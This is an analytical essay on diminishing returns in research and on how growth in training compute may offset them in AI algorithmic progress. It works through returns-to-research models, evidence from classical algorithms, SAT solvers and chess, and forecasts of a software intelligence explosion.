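Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the answer depends on how an idea is defined. Two definitions fit the same data. If each idea increases the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose 64,197-fold, because chips gained far more transistors a year in 2014 than in 1971.

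Guzey and colleagues also show that Bloom and colleagues defined output differently between examples, using percentage growth for chips and crops but years of life saved for medicine. Bloom and colleagues chose years of life saved because life expectancy had risen roughly in a straight line, but so had crop yields. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing whichever definition makes past output look constant will make any increase in the number of researchers look like falling productivity.

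This is a good objection to the word "ideas", but it matters less for forecasts of AI. The compute-equivalent gain is a ratio, so forecasts depend on how much effort the next percentage gain takes. In the speedrun, ten seconds was 0.4% of the original training time and 13% of the June 2026 time. Counting each ten-second saving as one idea would show little about how quickly training was becoming more efficient.

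A newer objection uses patents to count ideas directly. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked patents to the whole population of American firms from 1977 to 2021. They found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose from 1977 to 2017. The ratio fell among publicly listed firms, which many earlier studies relied on, but even there, breakthrough patents per dollar rose.

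Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patents change when its research spending does. Doubling spending was associated with about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken. The growth that remained after accounting for patents did decline. They therefore think the slowdown may come from other causes, such as firms benefiting less from each other's ideas.

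Patent counts are an imperfect measure of new ideas, since many important ideas are never patented and firms may have become more willing to file. Fort and colleagues address the second problem by counting citations and breakthrough patents, but they acknowledge that ideas outside the patent system could have become harder to find. Even so, falling growth per researcher is weaker evidence about the supply of ideas than it first seems.

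Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) suggest another explanation in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. They found that the returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply from 1976 to 2018, and they concluded that research results must also be going out of date faster. A firm may then find as many ideas as before while its technology improves no faster, because more of them replace ideas that have lost their value. AI has a version of this problem when larger training runs make old filters and settings obsolete.

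### Algorithms that gain value with problem size

Economic data reflect many things besides the supply of ideas. Classical algorithms are easier to study because researchers can often prove how many steps each one takes. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each made up of algorithms that solve the same problem exactly. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with problem size.

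The value of such an improvement depends on the size of the problem. Going from n steps to log₂ n steps saves a factor of 2 at n = 4 and a factor of 4 at n = 16. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the total gain from better algorithms is a factor of 15 for 100 items and about 4 million for 100 million items. The table shows how much the calculated pace of progress changes with problem size.

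| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The algorithms are the same in every row, so someone whose problems grew from a thousand items to a billion would have seen much faster progress without any extra discoveries, just as developers with growing training runs gained more from the Transformer. Nearly half of the algorithm families hardly improved even for large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because someone replaced an algorithm that took exponentially many steps with one that took far fewer.

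Discoveries, by contrast, became less frequent. In the 1970s, researchers founded 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of the existing ones. Both rates fell in later decades, although computers could handle ever larger problems. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may already have been as good as possible, that the easy improvements may have run out, or that researchers may have moved to approximate methods.

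This record counts against the idea that more computing power always brings more algorithmic discoveries, but it is an imperfect test for AI, where researchers usually have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works. A theorist can prove that an algorithm will be faster on a huge problem without running it, so computing power was probably never the main constraint on these discoveries. Sherry and Thompson's count also leaves out approximate methods and better implementations, where faster machines may have helped more.

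### Break-even sizes

An algorithm with better growth can still be slower on small problems. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes 2n³ − n² additions and multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to divide each matrix into four blocks and use seven block multiplications instead of eight, at the cost of 18 block additions instead of four. Using his method once takes

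1.75n³ + 2.75n²

operations, which is fewer than the ordinary method needs once n is above 15. Repeating the trick inside the blocks, down to blocks of size 8, gives a gain of about 2x when n is around a thousand and 7x when it is around a million. On real machines the break-even size is much larger, because moving the extra blocks in and out of memory takes time and chipmakers have optimized heavily for the ordinary method.

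Some algorithms would overtake older ones only at problem sizes that nobody will ever reach. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 multiplies two n-by-n matrices in a number of steps that grows as about n^2.38, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's algorithm. Sherry and Thompson found no implementation of it or its successors, because the constants multiplying these powers are enormous. If the constant were a million times larger than Strassen's, the two algorithms would break even at an n of about 10¹⁴. A matrix of that size would have about 10²⁸ entries, far too many for any computer to store.

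Sherry and Thompson found that large overheads are rare, so Robin Hanson's overhead mechanism does not seem to explain most progress in classical algorithms. They reconstructed the actual step counts of the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and for most of these the improvement was nearly the same with the constants included. The families they could not reconstruct may have larger overheads, since the steps of complicated algorithms are harder to count.

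### A limit that did not exist

Researchers can also be wrong about how much room for improvement is left. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Theorists had reduced this to about 1.307ⁿ, but by 2026 further work was changing only distant decimal places of the 1.307. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that the time must always grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

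AI systems refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two theorists, gives the exponent of OpenAI's algorithm as proportional to

n × log log n / √(log n)

which grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by an internal research model. Both companies' algorithms also count the solutions, which is a harder task. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis, including the claim that finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network takes exponential time. Those results no longer have that support, so some algorithms that looked close to the best possible may have room for improvement.

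The practical gain so far is zero. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the better version of its algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions), a number with more than 39,000 digits. For an input with 100 variables, trying every combination could take about 10³⁰ attempts, while 1.307ⁿ is only about 4 × 10¹¹. The new algorithm would therefore be far worse than older ones on any problem a computer can store.

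This discovery added nothing to the pool of improvements at any realistic size. It may still lead to useful methods if somebody can shrink the overhead or use part of the proof elsewhere. It also shows that compute can contribute to algorithms by training the AI models that find them. That training took a great deal of compute, though nobody needed a computer large enough to run the algorithm itself.

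### Old software on new machines

Practical SAT solvers work well on many real problems despite poor worst-case guarantees. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) ran old and new solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019. It gave each solver 15 minutes per problem and counted how many of 200 problems it solved.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
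| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The best new solver solved 106 problems on the old computer, while the best old solver solved 93 on the new computer. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The two also reinforced each other. The new computer let the three old solvers solve 27 more problems on average, and the three new ones 97 more.

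The solvers' ranking also changed. Grasp was the best of the old solvers on the 1999 computer but gained almost nothing from 20 years of hardware improvements, while siege went from last to first. Among the new solvers, MapleSat19 did worst on the old computer and best on the new one. Someone choosing a solver by its results on the 1999 computer would have chosen the wrong one for 2019.

Some of this may reflect memory and compatibility more than speed. The old computer had 1.5 GB of memory and the new one 128 GB, and some old solvers needed changes before they would run on a modern system. The problems came from contests held in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often tuned solvers on them, which probably favoured the newer solvers. The table counts problems solved rather than measuring compute-equivalent gain, so it doesn't show how much hardware each new solver replaces.

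*Measuring hardware overhang* gives an estimate of that kind for chess. It tested Stockfish 8, a strong conventional chess program, while limiting how many positions the program could examine. Stockfish reached the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion until 2000, with the computing power of an ordinary 1994 desktop. In 1997, IBM had needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat him. Better software was worth at most a 100 to 1,000 times increase in compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

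The advantage shrank on even slower machines, where no program can examine enough positions to play well. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of about 3,000 on an old processor. Neural-network programs can beat conventional ones on modern hardware, so the better approach again depends on the machine. The experimenter simulated slow computers by limiting the search but did not reduce memory, which may have made the old machines look more capable than they were.

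Neither comparison shows that people could have written the newer programs earlier. Stockfish's developers could test changes on machines far faster than a 1994 desktop, and a program that runs well on an old computer may have taken thousands of test games on new ones to develop. The newer programs' gain on old hardware is therefore an upper limit on what research would have achieved without better hardware.

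## Does compute growth offset diminishing returns in AI research?

Growth in compute probably offsets some of the rising difficulty of AI research, but nobody has measured how much. Most published estimates of the returns to research (r) leave out the growth of training runs, so they credit researchers with progress that came from larger runs. Even a modest correction can lower an estimate of r from well above one to about one, which is the threshold in the debate about a software intelligence explosion.

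### A model with both forces

Adding the size of the largest training runs to METR's formula for the NanoGPT speedrun, along with an exponent on research effort, gives

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β) × C^φ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, C is the compute frontier and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at once, and it is below one if they duplicate each other's work. As before, β measures how quickly research gets harder. φ measures how much a higher compute frontier opens up new improvements. A tenfold rise in the frontier makes the same researchers about twice as productive if φ is 0.3, and has no effect on their productivity if φ is zero.

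Economists have used the version without C since 1995, when Charles Jones proposed it for economic growth. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reviews ways of fitting it to data, including on software.

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the forces that speed research up must exactly balance the one that slows it down. Taking logarithms of the formula and following them over time gives

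β × g_A = λ × g_R + φ × g_C

where each g is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor, so tripling every year gives 1.10. The left side is the rate at which research gets harder. The right side has the two things that make up for it, growth in research effort and growth in compute.

The returns to research are r = λ/β. If r is 1.7, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.5 times as much work as the one before, and if r is 0.63, it takes three times as much. Solving the steady-growth equation for r gives

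r = g_A / (g_R + (φ/λ) × g_C)

### A worked case

Suppose λ is 1 and that each year efficiency grows 3x, research effort 2x and training compute 4.1x. The corresponding continuous growth rates are 1.10, 0.69 and 1.41.

If φ is zero, r is 1.10/0.69, or about 1.6. If φ is 0.3, the denominator rises to 1.12 and r falls to about 0.98. Growth in compute then offsets 38% of the rising difficulty, and growth in research effort offsets the other 62%. An analyst who ignored φ would overestimate research productivity by about 60%.

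The gap widens if researchers reduce each other's productivity. With λ at 0.6 and φ still at 0.3, r falls to 0.79, while the estimate that leaves out φ stays at 1.6.

The growth rates are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown 4–5x a year since 2010 and that staff at leading AI companies has grown 2–3x a year. The φ value of 0.3, however, is only an illustration.

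Some improvements may become available as models become more capable, whether through larger training runs or better algorithms. If so, algorithmic research would also open new improvements, offsetting part of its own rising difficulty. The worked figures for r would not change, because β in the steady-growth equation would then measure the difficulty that remains after this offset.

### One record, several explanations

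The effects of research effort and compute are hard to separate in historical data because both have grown quickly at the same time. In the worked case, compute grows 4.1x whenever research effort doubles, so C^0.3 rises as fast as R^0.61. The data would therefore look the same whether λ is 1 and φ is 0.3, or λ is 1.61 and there is no renewal.

An estimated λ of 1.61 would look suspicious, because it means doubling the number of researchers triples the pace of progress. But if the true λ were 0.39, the same renewal would raise the estimate to 1, and nobody would have reason to suspect a missing input.

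Real data are much worse than this ideal record. Erdil and colleagues explain that even the law without compute has three unknowns, so fitting it takes at least four measurements of efficiency at different dates, and more if the measurements are noisy. Adding φ takes at least one more measurement, from a period when compute and research effort grew at different rates. Erdil and colleagues often could not show that any measure of research effort improved the fit. If the data cannot rule out that research effort has no effect, they are unlikely to show how much progress came from effort and how much from compute.

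Erdil and colleagues also warn that analysts may choose the wrong input. For chess programs, an analyst could count the people working on the best few programs or everyone working on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count usually grows much faster, which makes r look lower. They add that leaving out an input, such as compute for experiments, makes r look higher.

Spending on data may also count as research effort. According to Anson Ho of Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and related expenses. If that spending has grown faster than the number of researchers, a headcount understates the growth in effort.

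### Old improvements that gain value

Growth in compute can also raise measured efficiency by making old improvements more valuable, without adding to the improvements left to find. In the fits by Gundlach and colleagues, the modern Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM rises with compute to the power 0.28. With compute growing 4.1x a year, this multiplies measured efficiency by about 1.5 each year, even without new discoveries.

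If the 3x annual gain in the worked case includes all of this, new discoveries account for only about 2x a year, and r falls from 1.6 to 1.0 with φ still at zero. If φ is also 0.3, r falls to 0.63.

An r of about 1 could mean that larger runs keep opening new improvements, or that developers are getting more out of the Transformer. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage is growing is much stronger than the evidence that larger runs keep opening new improvements. How much this growing advantage inflates the 3x figure depends on the baseline algorithm.

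### How fast does efficiency grow?

The growth rate of efficiency is the numerator in r, and estimates of it vary widely. The 3x in the worked case is rounded from the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In February 2026, Ho collected later estimates, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and several from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

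| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3x | 2x to 40x |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, main method | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, direct observation | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, simple regression | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20x | 2x to 200x |
| Ho's own guess (2026) | 10x | 2x to 50x |

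The ranges are not strictly comparable because those for MIRI and Ho's guess are 80% intervals, most of the others are 95% intervals, and the one for direct observation is the spread of results.

Researchers have used two main methods to estimate how fast training efficiency improves. One is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and fit a line to their training compute over time. These lines are often based on only a few models, which can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving fivefold every month, it would improve about 240-million-fold in a year.

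These lines measure catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of performance falls. Distillation makes catching up much easier. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. That counts as a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, though it depended on someone else's larger training run. Some catch-up progress is therefore a by-product of growth in compute, which makes the MIRI figures weaker evidence of how quickly researchers improve the best models.

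The other method is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and date. Ho's 2024 estimate of 3x a year relies heavily on this method, as does the main result in *A Rosetta Stone*. One of Ho's papers assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected to this assumption, and Ho considers the objection potentially devastating. According to Ho, Whitfill showed that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as one ninth of the estimate. Dividing the growth rate by nine would turn 3x a year into about 1.13x and lower r in the worked case from 1.6 to 0.18. The same problem makes φ hard to measure, because the developers with the largest runs also tend to have the best software.

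Ho still thinks that software improves several-fold a year, partly because different methods agree on that much. He also points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, which implies an improvement of 2x to 5x a year. His higher guess of 10x a year includes post-training, which most of the other estimates capture only in part. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to check that guess.

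### Estimates of the returns to research

The most widely used estimate of r for AI comes from Epoch AI's work on image recognition. Its researchers measured effort by the number of people in the field and compared it with how quickly training became more efficient. Their median estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson list this and other estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

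| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest, but it shows most clearly how scale affects r. Eth and Davidson took the median rate of improvement that Sherry and Thompson found, 28% a year, and divided it by growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. But the 28% applies to problems with a billion items. The same calculation gives an r of about 2 for a million items and about 0.9 for a thousand, although the researchers and their discoveries are the same.

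Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is an r between 1 and 4. This is higher than the image-recognition estimate mainly because they also count post-training and improvements in capability, each of which might raise r by up to a factor of two. They lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing, partly because researchers could run fewer experiments than if it kept growing. Each new scale of hardware may also have had its own easy improvements. If so, research at a fixed scale would get harder faster than the historical data suggest.

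Davidson and Houlden tried to put numbers on these adjustments:

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Add the value of more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add post-training | 4 |
| Remove growth in experiment compute | 3 |
| Remove growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. Their r of 1.2 and Epoch AI's r of 1.4 are different quantities. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when the improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Doubling training efficiency can count as two doublings of software, because a more capable model may be more useful than twice as many copies.

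Davidson and Houlden's reduction of r from 3 to 1.7 is a rare published attempt to quantify how much growth in hardware scale has helped algorithmic progress. OpenAI had found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition halved every 16 months. Epoch AI's estimate, which was not limited to one performance level, was 9 months. Davidson and Houlden multiplied r by 9/16 because they thought only the slower pace would continue if hardware scale stayed fixed.

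In the worked case, a correction of that size corresponds to a φ of about 0.38 if renewal explains the whole correction. That value is probably too high, because the faster pace also includes old improvements that became more valuable as runs grew. The two studies also used different methods and covered different years, so some of the gap may be unrelated to scale. Results from image recognition also may not apply well to language models.

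A commenter on Josephson's post makes the same argument about language models. Responding to an earlier comment that the largest advances Josephson discussed first appeared in tiny experiments, the commenter argued that if most breakthroughs bring larger benefits at larger scales, the pace of progress may have depended on moving to those scales. In that case, returns would diminish much more steeply with compute held constant. The commenter suggested estimating the effect by comparing gains at small and large scales and accounting for how fast compute has grown.

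Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from Gundlach and colleagues that allow a rough version of this estimate. Pretraining algorithms improved by about 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. On a logarithmic scale, the first rate is 44% of the second, which is a somewhat larger correction than 9/16 and would reduce an r of 1.6 to 0.7. However, most of the difference between the two rates comes from the growing value of the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, so it provides very little evidence about φ.

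Cunningham and colleagues get an r of 1 before any correction for scale. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, and they count experiment compute as well as staff as research effort. Staff numbers have grown 2–3x a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3x, so tripling is a reasonable middle figure. Correcting for scale, with a φ of 0.3 and training compute growing 4.1x a year, would lower their r to 0.72.

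These ratios all assume that efficiency grows at a constant rate. The first commenter under Josephson's post accepted the reply's point and wondered whether progress had been steady or had been speeding up. If the growth rate rose by 10% a year, r in the worked case without renewal would be about 1.8 instead of 1.6. If progress has been slowing down, r would be below 1.6.

### Faster progress, but less of it from research

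Ho argues that some recent evidence raises estimates of r and some lowers them. Many estimates assume that software improves 3x a year, but he now thinks the rate is closer to 10x, which would make research look more productive. However, much of the measured gain may have come from using a few old improvements in larger training runs, in which case research contributed less than it appears. He thinks the net effect is unclear.

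The table uses the model to show the rough sizes involved, assuming a λ of 1, research effort that grows 2x a year, and compute that grows 4.1x a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | r if φ = 0 | r if φ = 0.3 | r if φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3x | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10x | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

In this model, the faster rate only about doubles r, rather than raising it several-fold as Ho expects, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain. Even so, the speed of progress affects r more than φ does over this range. If efficiency really improves 10x a year, r drops below one only if φ exceeds 1.1. A tenfold rise in the frontier would then have to make researchers about 14 times as productive, which seems very unlikely.

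Combining the new figure for progress with the old one for effort would be a mistake, though, because the 10x includes recent gains from post-training and data, and developers have put far more into both. AI systems also do a growing share of the research. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort in this broad sense grew 4x a year, a 10x efficiency gain would give an r of 1.7 without renewal and 1.3 with a φ of 0.3. Ho also says he is unsure how fast software improved before post-training became so important.

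The correction for scale may not apply equally to all of this progress, because it is based on experiments with architectures and on the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. If most recent progress comes from better training data, as Ho suspects, the growth of training runs may explain less of it. The results on filtering show that the value of data can also depend on scale, but nobody has measured how much this matters across all the data companies now use.

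The central estimates of r for AI therefore lie on both sides of one, and a plausible change in either the rate of progress or φ would move them across it. The size of the scale correction is uncertain, but its direction is fairly secure, since leaving out something that helped can only make research look more productive.

### How to measure φ

To measure φ, researchers have to find or create a situation in which training compute and research effort grow at different rates. Developers differ in how fast their compute grows relative to their research effort. Suppose two companies both double their research effort every year, but only one increases the size of its training runs. If φ is 0.3, efficiency at the company with growing runs would keep improving 3x a year, while the other company's rate of improvement would eventually settle at about 2x a year. If φ is zero, both would improve at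 the same rate.

Companies with faster-growing compute also tend to attract better researchers, which would make φ look larger than it is. Export controls could help correct for this, because they limit a company's compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of its research. But ideas spread through papers, departing staff and distillation, so a company with small runs can benefit from improvements that others found in large ones, which would make φ look smaller. Comparing companies would work best for improvements that competitors can't easily copy.

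Capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. This is only slight evidence against a large φ, because any slowdown would be gradual. In the worked case with a φ of 0.3, the pace would fall from 3x to about 2.3x a year after twelve months without growth in compute. Current methods could not detect a change that small, because their estimates have ranges like 2x to 50x. Developers also had more chips for experiments during that year, and there is little public information on the training compute of models released since 2024.

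Experiments would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare how much progress each team makes. They admit that this would be expensive, but it would cost less with AI agents in place of human researchers. Companies could spend even less by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

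Davidson and Houlden report that the AI 2027 project, which published a scenario of very rapid AI progress, interviewed AI researchers who expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. If smaller training runs caused the whole slowdown, φ would be about 0.22. But having less compute would also limit how many experiments the researchers could run, and the question didn't separate the two effects.

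An experiment could isolate the effect of run size by holding total compute fixed. Two groups might each receive 10²² FLOP, with one limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP per run and the other to 10²⁰. Both would start from the best recipe known at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The experimenters would then retune everything the groups found and test it at 10²⁰ FLOP. If the group with larger runs found more valuable improvements despite running far fewer tests, run size would matter for discovery. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would show whether the advantage persists when frontier runs get larger, as a positive φ implies.

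AI agents make such an experiment much more practical. A company can run many copies of the same agent under different compute limits, so differences in skill can't explain the results. But the agents may remember methods that people discovered in larger runs, so the experimenters would have to count only previously unpublished improvements.

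## What would happen to algorithmic progress if compute or research were held back?

Algorithmic progress would probably slow if compute stopped growing. How much it slowed would depend on whether AI researchers could make up for the missing compute, which is the central dispute about a software intelligence explosion. Scale-dependent improvements make a cap on training runs more effective, but they also make it harder to restrain research while training runs keep growing.

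### How an explosion would work

Davidson and Houlden model a company that has automated its AI research and gets no more chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which leads to still better software. But each improvement is harder to find than the one before. In their model, each doubling of software takes

2^(β − λα)

times as long as the previous one. As before, β measures how quickly research gets harder, and λ how much researchers get in each other's way. α is the weight of research labour relative to experiment compute. Because compute is fixed, the returns to research here are r = λα/β, and each doubling is quicker than the last only if r is above one.

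Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.25 for β, 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α, which gives an r of 1.2. Each doubling then takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Most of the speed in this case comes from the moment of automation, when 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher. They guess that automation would make software progress 8 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range of 2 to 32.

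They assume that software, in their broad sense, has recently doubled every three months, so the first doubling after automation would take about 11 days. Even with an r of 0.6, the first year would bring about 13 doublings, which would take about three years at the recent pace, before the slowdown became severe. A large burst of progress is therefore possible when r is below one, although progress could not keep accelerating.

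Overall, they give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten years of progress would. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) also assumed no growth in training compute, and its median forecast was about one year from an AI that can code as well as a company's best engineer to superintelligence.

### How far software could improve

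Davidson and Houlden lower r as software approaches its limits, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated AI researchers. They start from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. If the first automated researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient. To allow for uncertainty, they use a range of 100 to a million times.

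Davidson and Houlden then estimate how much better than human learning an algorithm could be. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. By the standards of Chinchilla scaling, that is far too little data for its size, and correcting the imbalance might give a gain of 10x to 100,000x. Better teaching material might give another 3x to 300x. Further gains might come from escaping the brain's physical constraints and letting AI systems share information directly. Together these gains come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but they lower the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

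Much of this is guesswork, and the total is far larger than any measured gain. The cited evidence includes an Epoch AI finding that training GPT-2 became about 100 times more efficient in three years, but no example of a much larger gain over any period.

The estimate for human learning nevertheless suggests that research at a fixed scale need not run out of improvements soon. Today's largest runs use about a hundred times 10²⁴ FLOP, so if the estimate is even roughly right, much better learning algorithms are possible at scales that developers have already passed. These algorithms could still be hard to find, because the brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years and its methods may not suit computer chips.

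### Would an explosion find less, or more?

In the Forethought note, Tillman argues that scale dependence could make an explosion either less or more likely. The argument that it makes one less likely uses an earlier version of the calculation by Gundlach and colleagues. With training runs growing as they actually did, efficiency improved 21,400-fold by 2025, doubling about every seven months. With training compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have improved only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain would have come from switching to the Transformer. If progress at fixed compute was so slow in the past, it may be slow during an explosion too.

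On the optimistic view, the number of improvements available in the past may be a poor guide to the number available later. If training runs had reached 10³² FLOP before an explosion began, AI researchers might find many algorithms that were unavailable at 10²⁷.

The pessimistic case has better evidence, since the studies of small models also found slower progress in those models than at the frontier. But few people have tried hard to improve small runs, and a freeze would leave developers at the current frontier, not at 10¹⁸ FLOP. They could still look for whatever improvements remained undiscovered there. Automated researchers could use these up quickly. In the earlier example of a field that stops gaining new improvements, the rate of discovery halves in under seven years. If research ran eight times as fast, that would take ten months.

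Applying Tillman's correction in full to Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 would be a mistake, because they had already reduced r to account for the fixed scale of hardware.

The optimistic case shows that there is more uncertainty, not that later pools are richer. More uncertainty raises the chance of an explosion only for someone who thought it unlikely. If an analyst's best guess for r is 0.7 and one standard deviation is a factor of 1.5, the chance that r is above one is 19%. Widening the standard deviation to a factor of 2.5 raises that chance to 35%. For an analyst whose best guess is 1.4, the same change lowers the chance from 80% to 64%.

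A later intelligence explosion could also be faster just because more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. So a fast explosion on much more hardware would not show that the pool of possible algorithmic improvements had grown.

### Can research labour replace experiments?

Even if plenty of improvements remain, researchers have to run experiments to find out which ones work, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson expresses this objection with a standard formula from economics:

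speed = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute and L is research labour, both relative to today's level, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, progress has a maximum speed however many researchers there are. Economists often express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). The table gives the formula's results with compute held fixed.

| ρ | Elasticity | Speed with 1,000x labour | Speed with 1,000,000x labour | Maximum speed |
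|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9x | 5.6x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10x | 24x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18x | 109x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 1 | 32x | 1,000x | none |

Epoch AI based its objection on an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to the first row. Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. He points out that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher improved from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best.

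Industries also tend to find ways around a scarce input over time, and AI systems might reorganize research in days or weeks. Finally, Davidson thinks a maximum speed below 10x is implausible, because an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones.

These are good reasons not to rely on manufacturing data, but they don't establish a value of ρ for AI. Davidson thinks the difference between a ρ of −0.2 and 0 matters little early in an explosion, but with a thousand times as much labour, progress is already three times slower at −0.2 than at 0. Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. His paper with Houlden gives higher chances for smaller explosions, assuming a ρ of zero.

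Davidson's reply about the size of experiments matters most for the unlocking model. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a company with fixed hardware can run more experiments at that capability. Davidson argues that experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are not the only ones that count, because progress did not slow over the past decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer of them. Their number fell, on Davidson's account, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute.

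But the unlocking model can explain that record just as well. Experiments became fewer but much larger, and their size may have opened new improvements. If hardware stopped growing, that source of improvements would end. Better algorithms could still open pools of improvements that depend on a model's capability, as reinforcement learning partly does, but not pools that depend on the number of operations in a run.

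### Evidence from AI companies

One study tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, using estimates of wages, staff numbers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When the input is raw research compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. When the input is the number of frontier-size experiments a company could run, the estimate is −0.10. An elasticity of substitution cannot be negative, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

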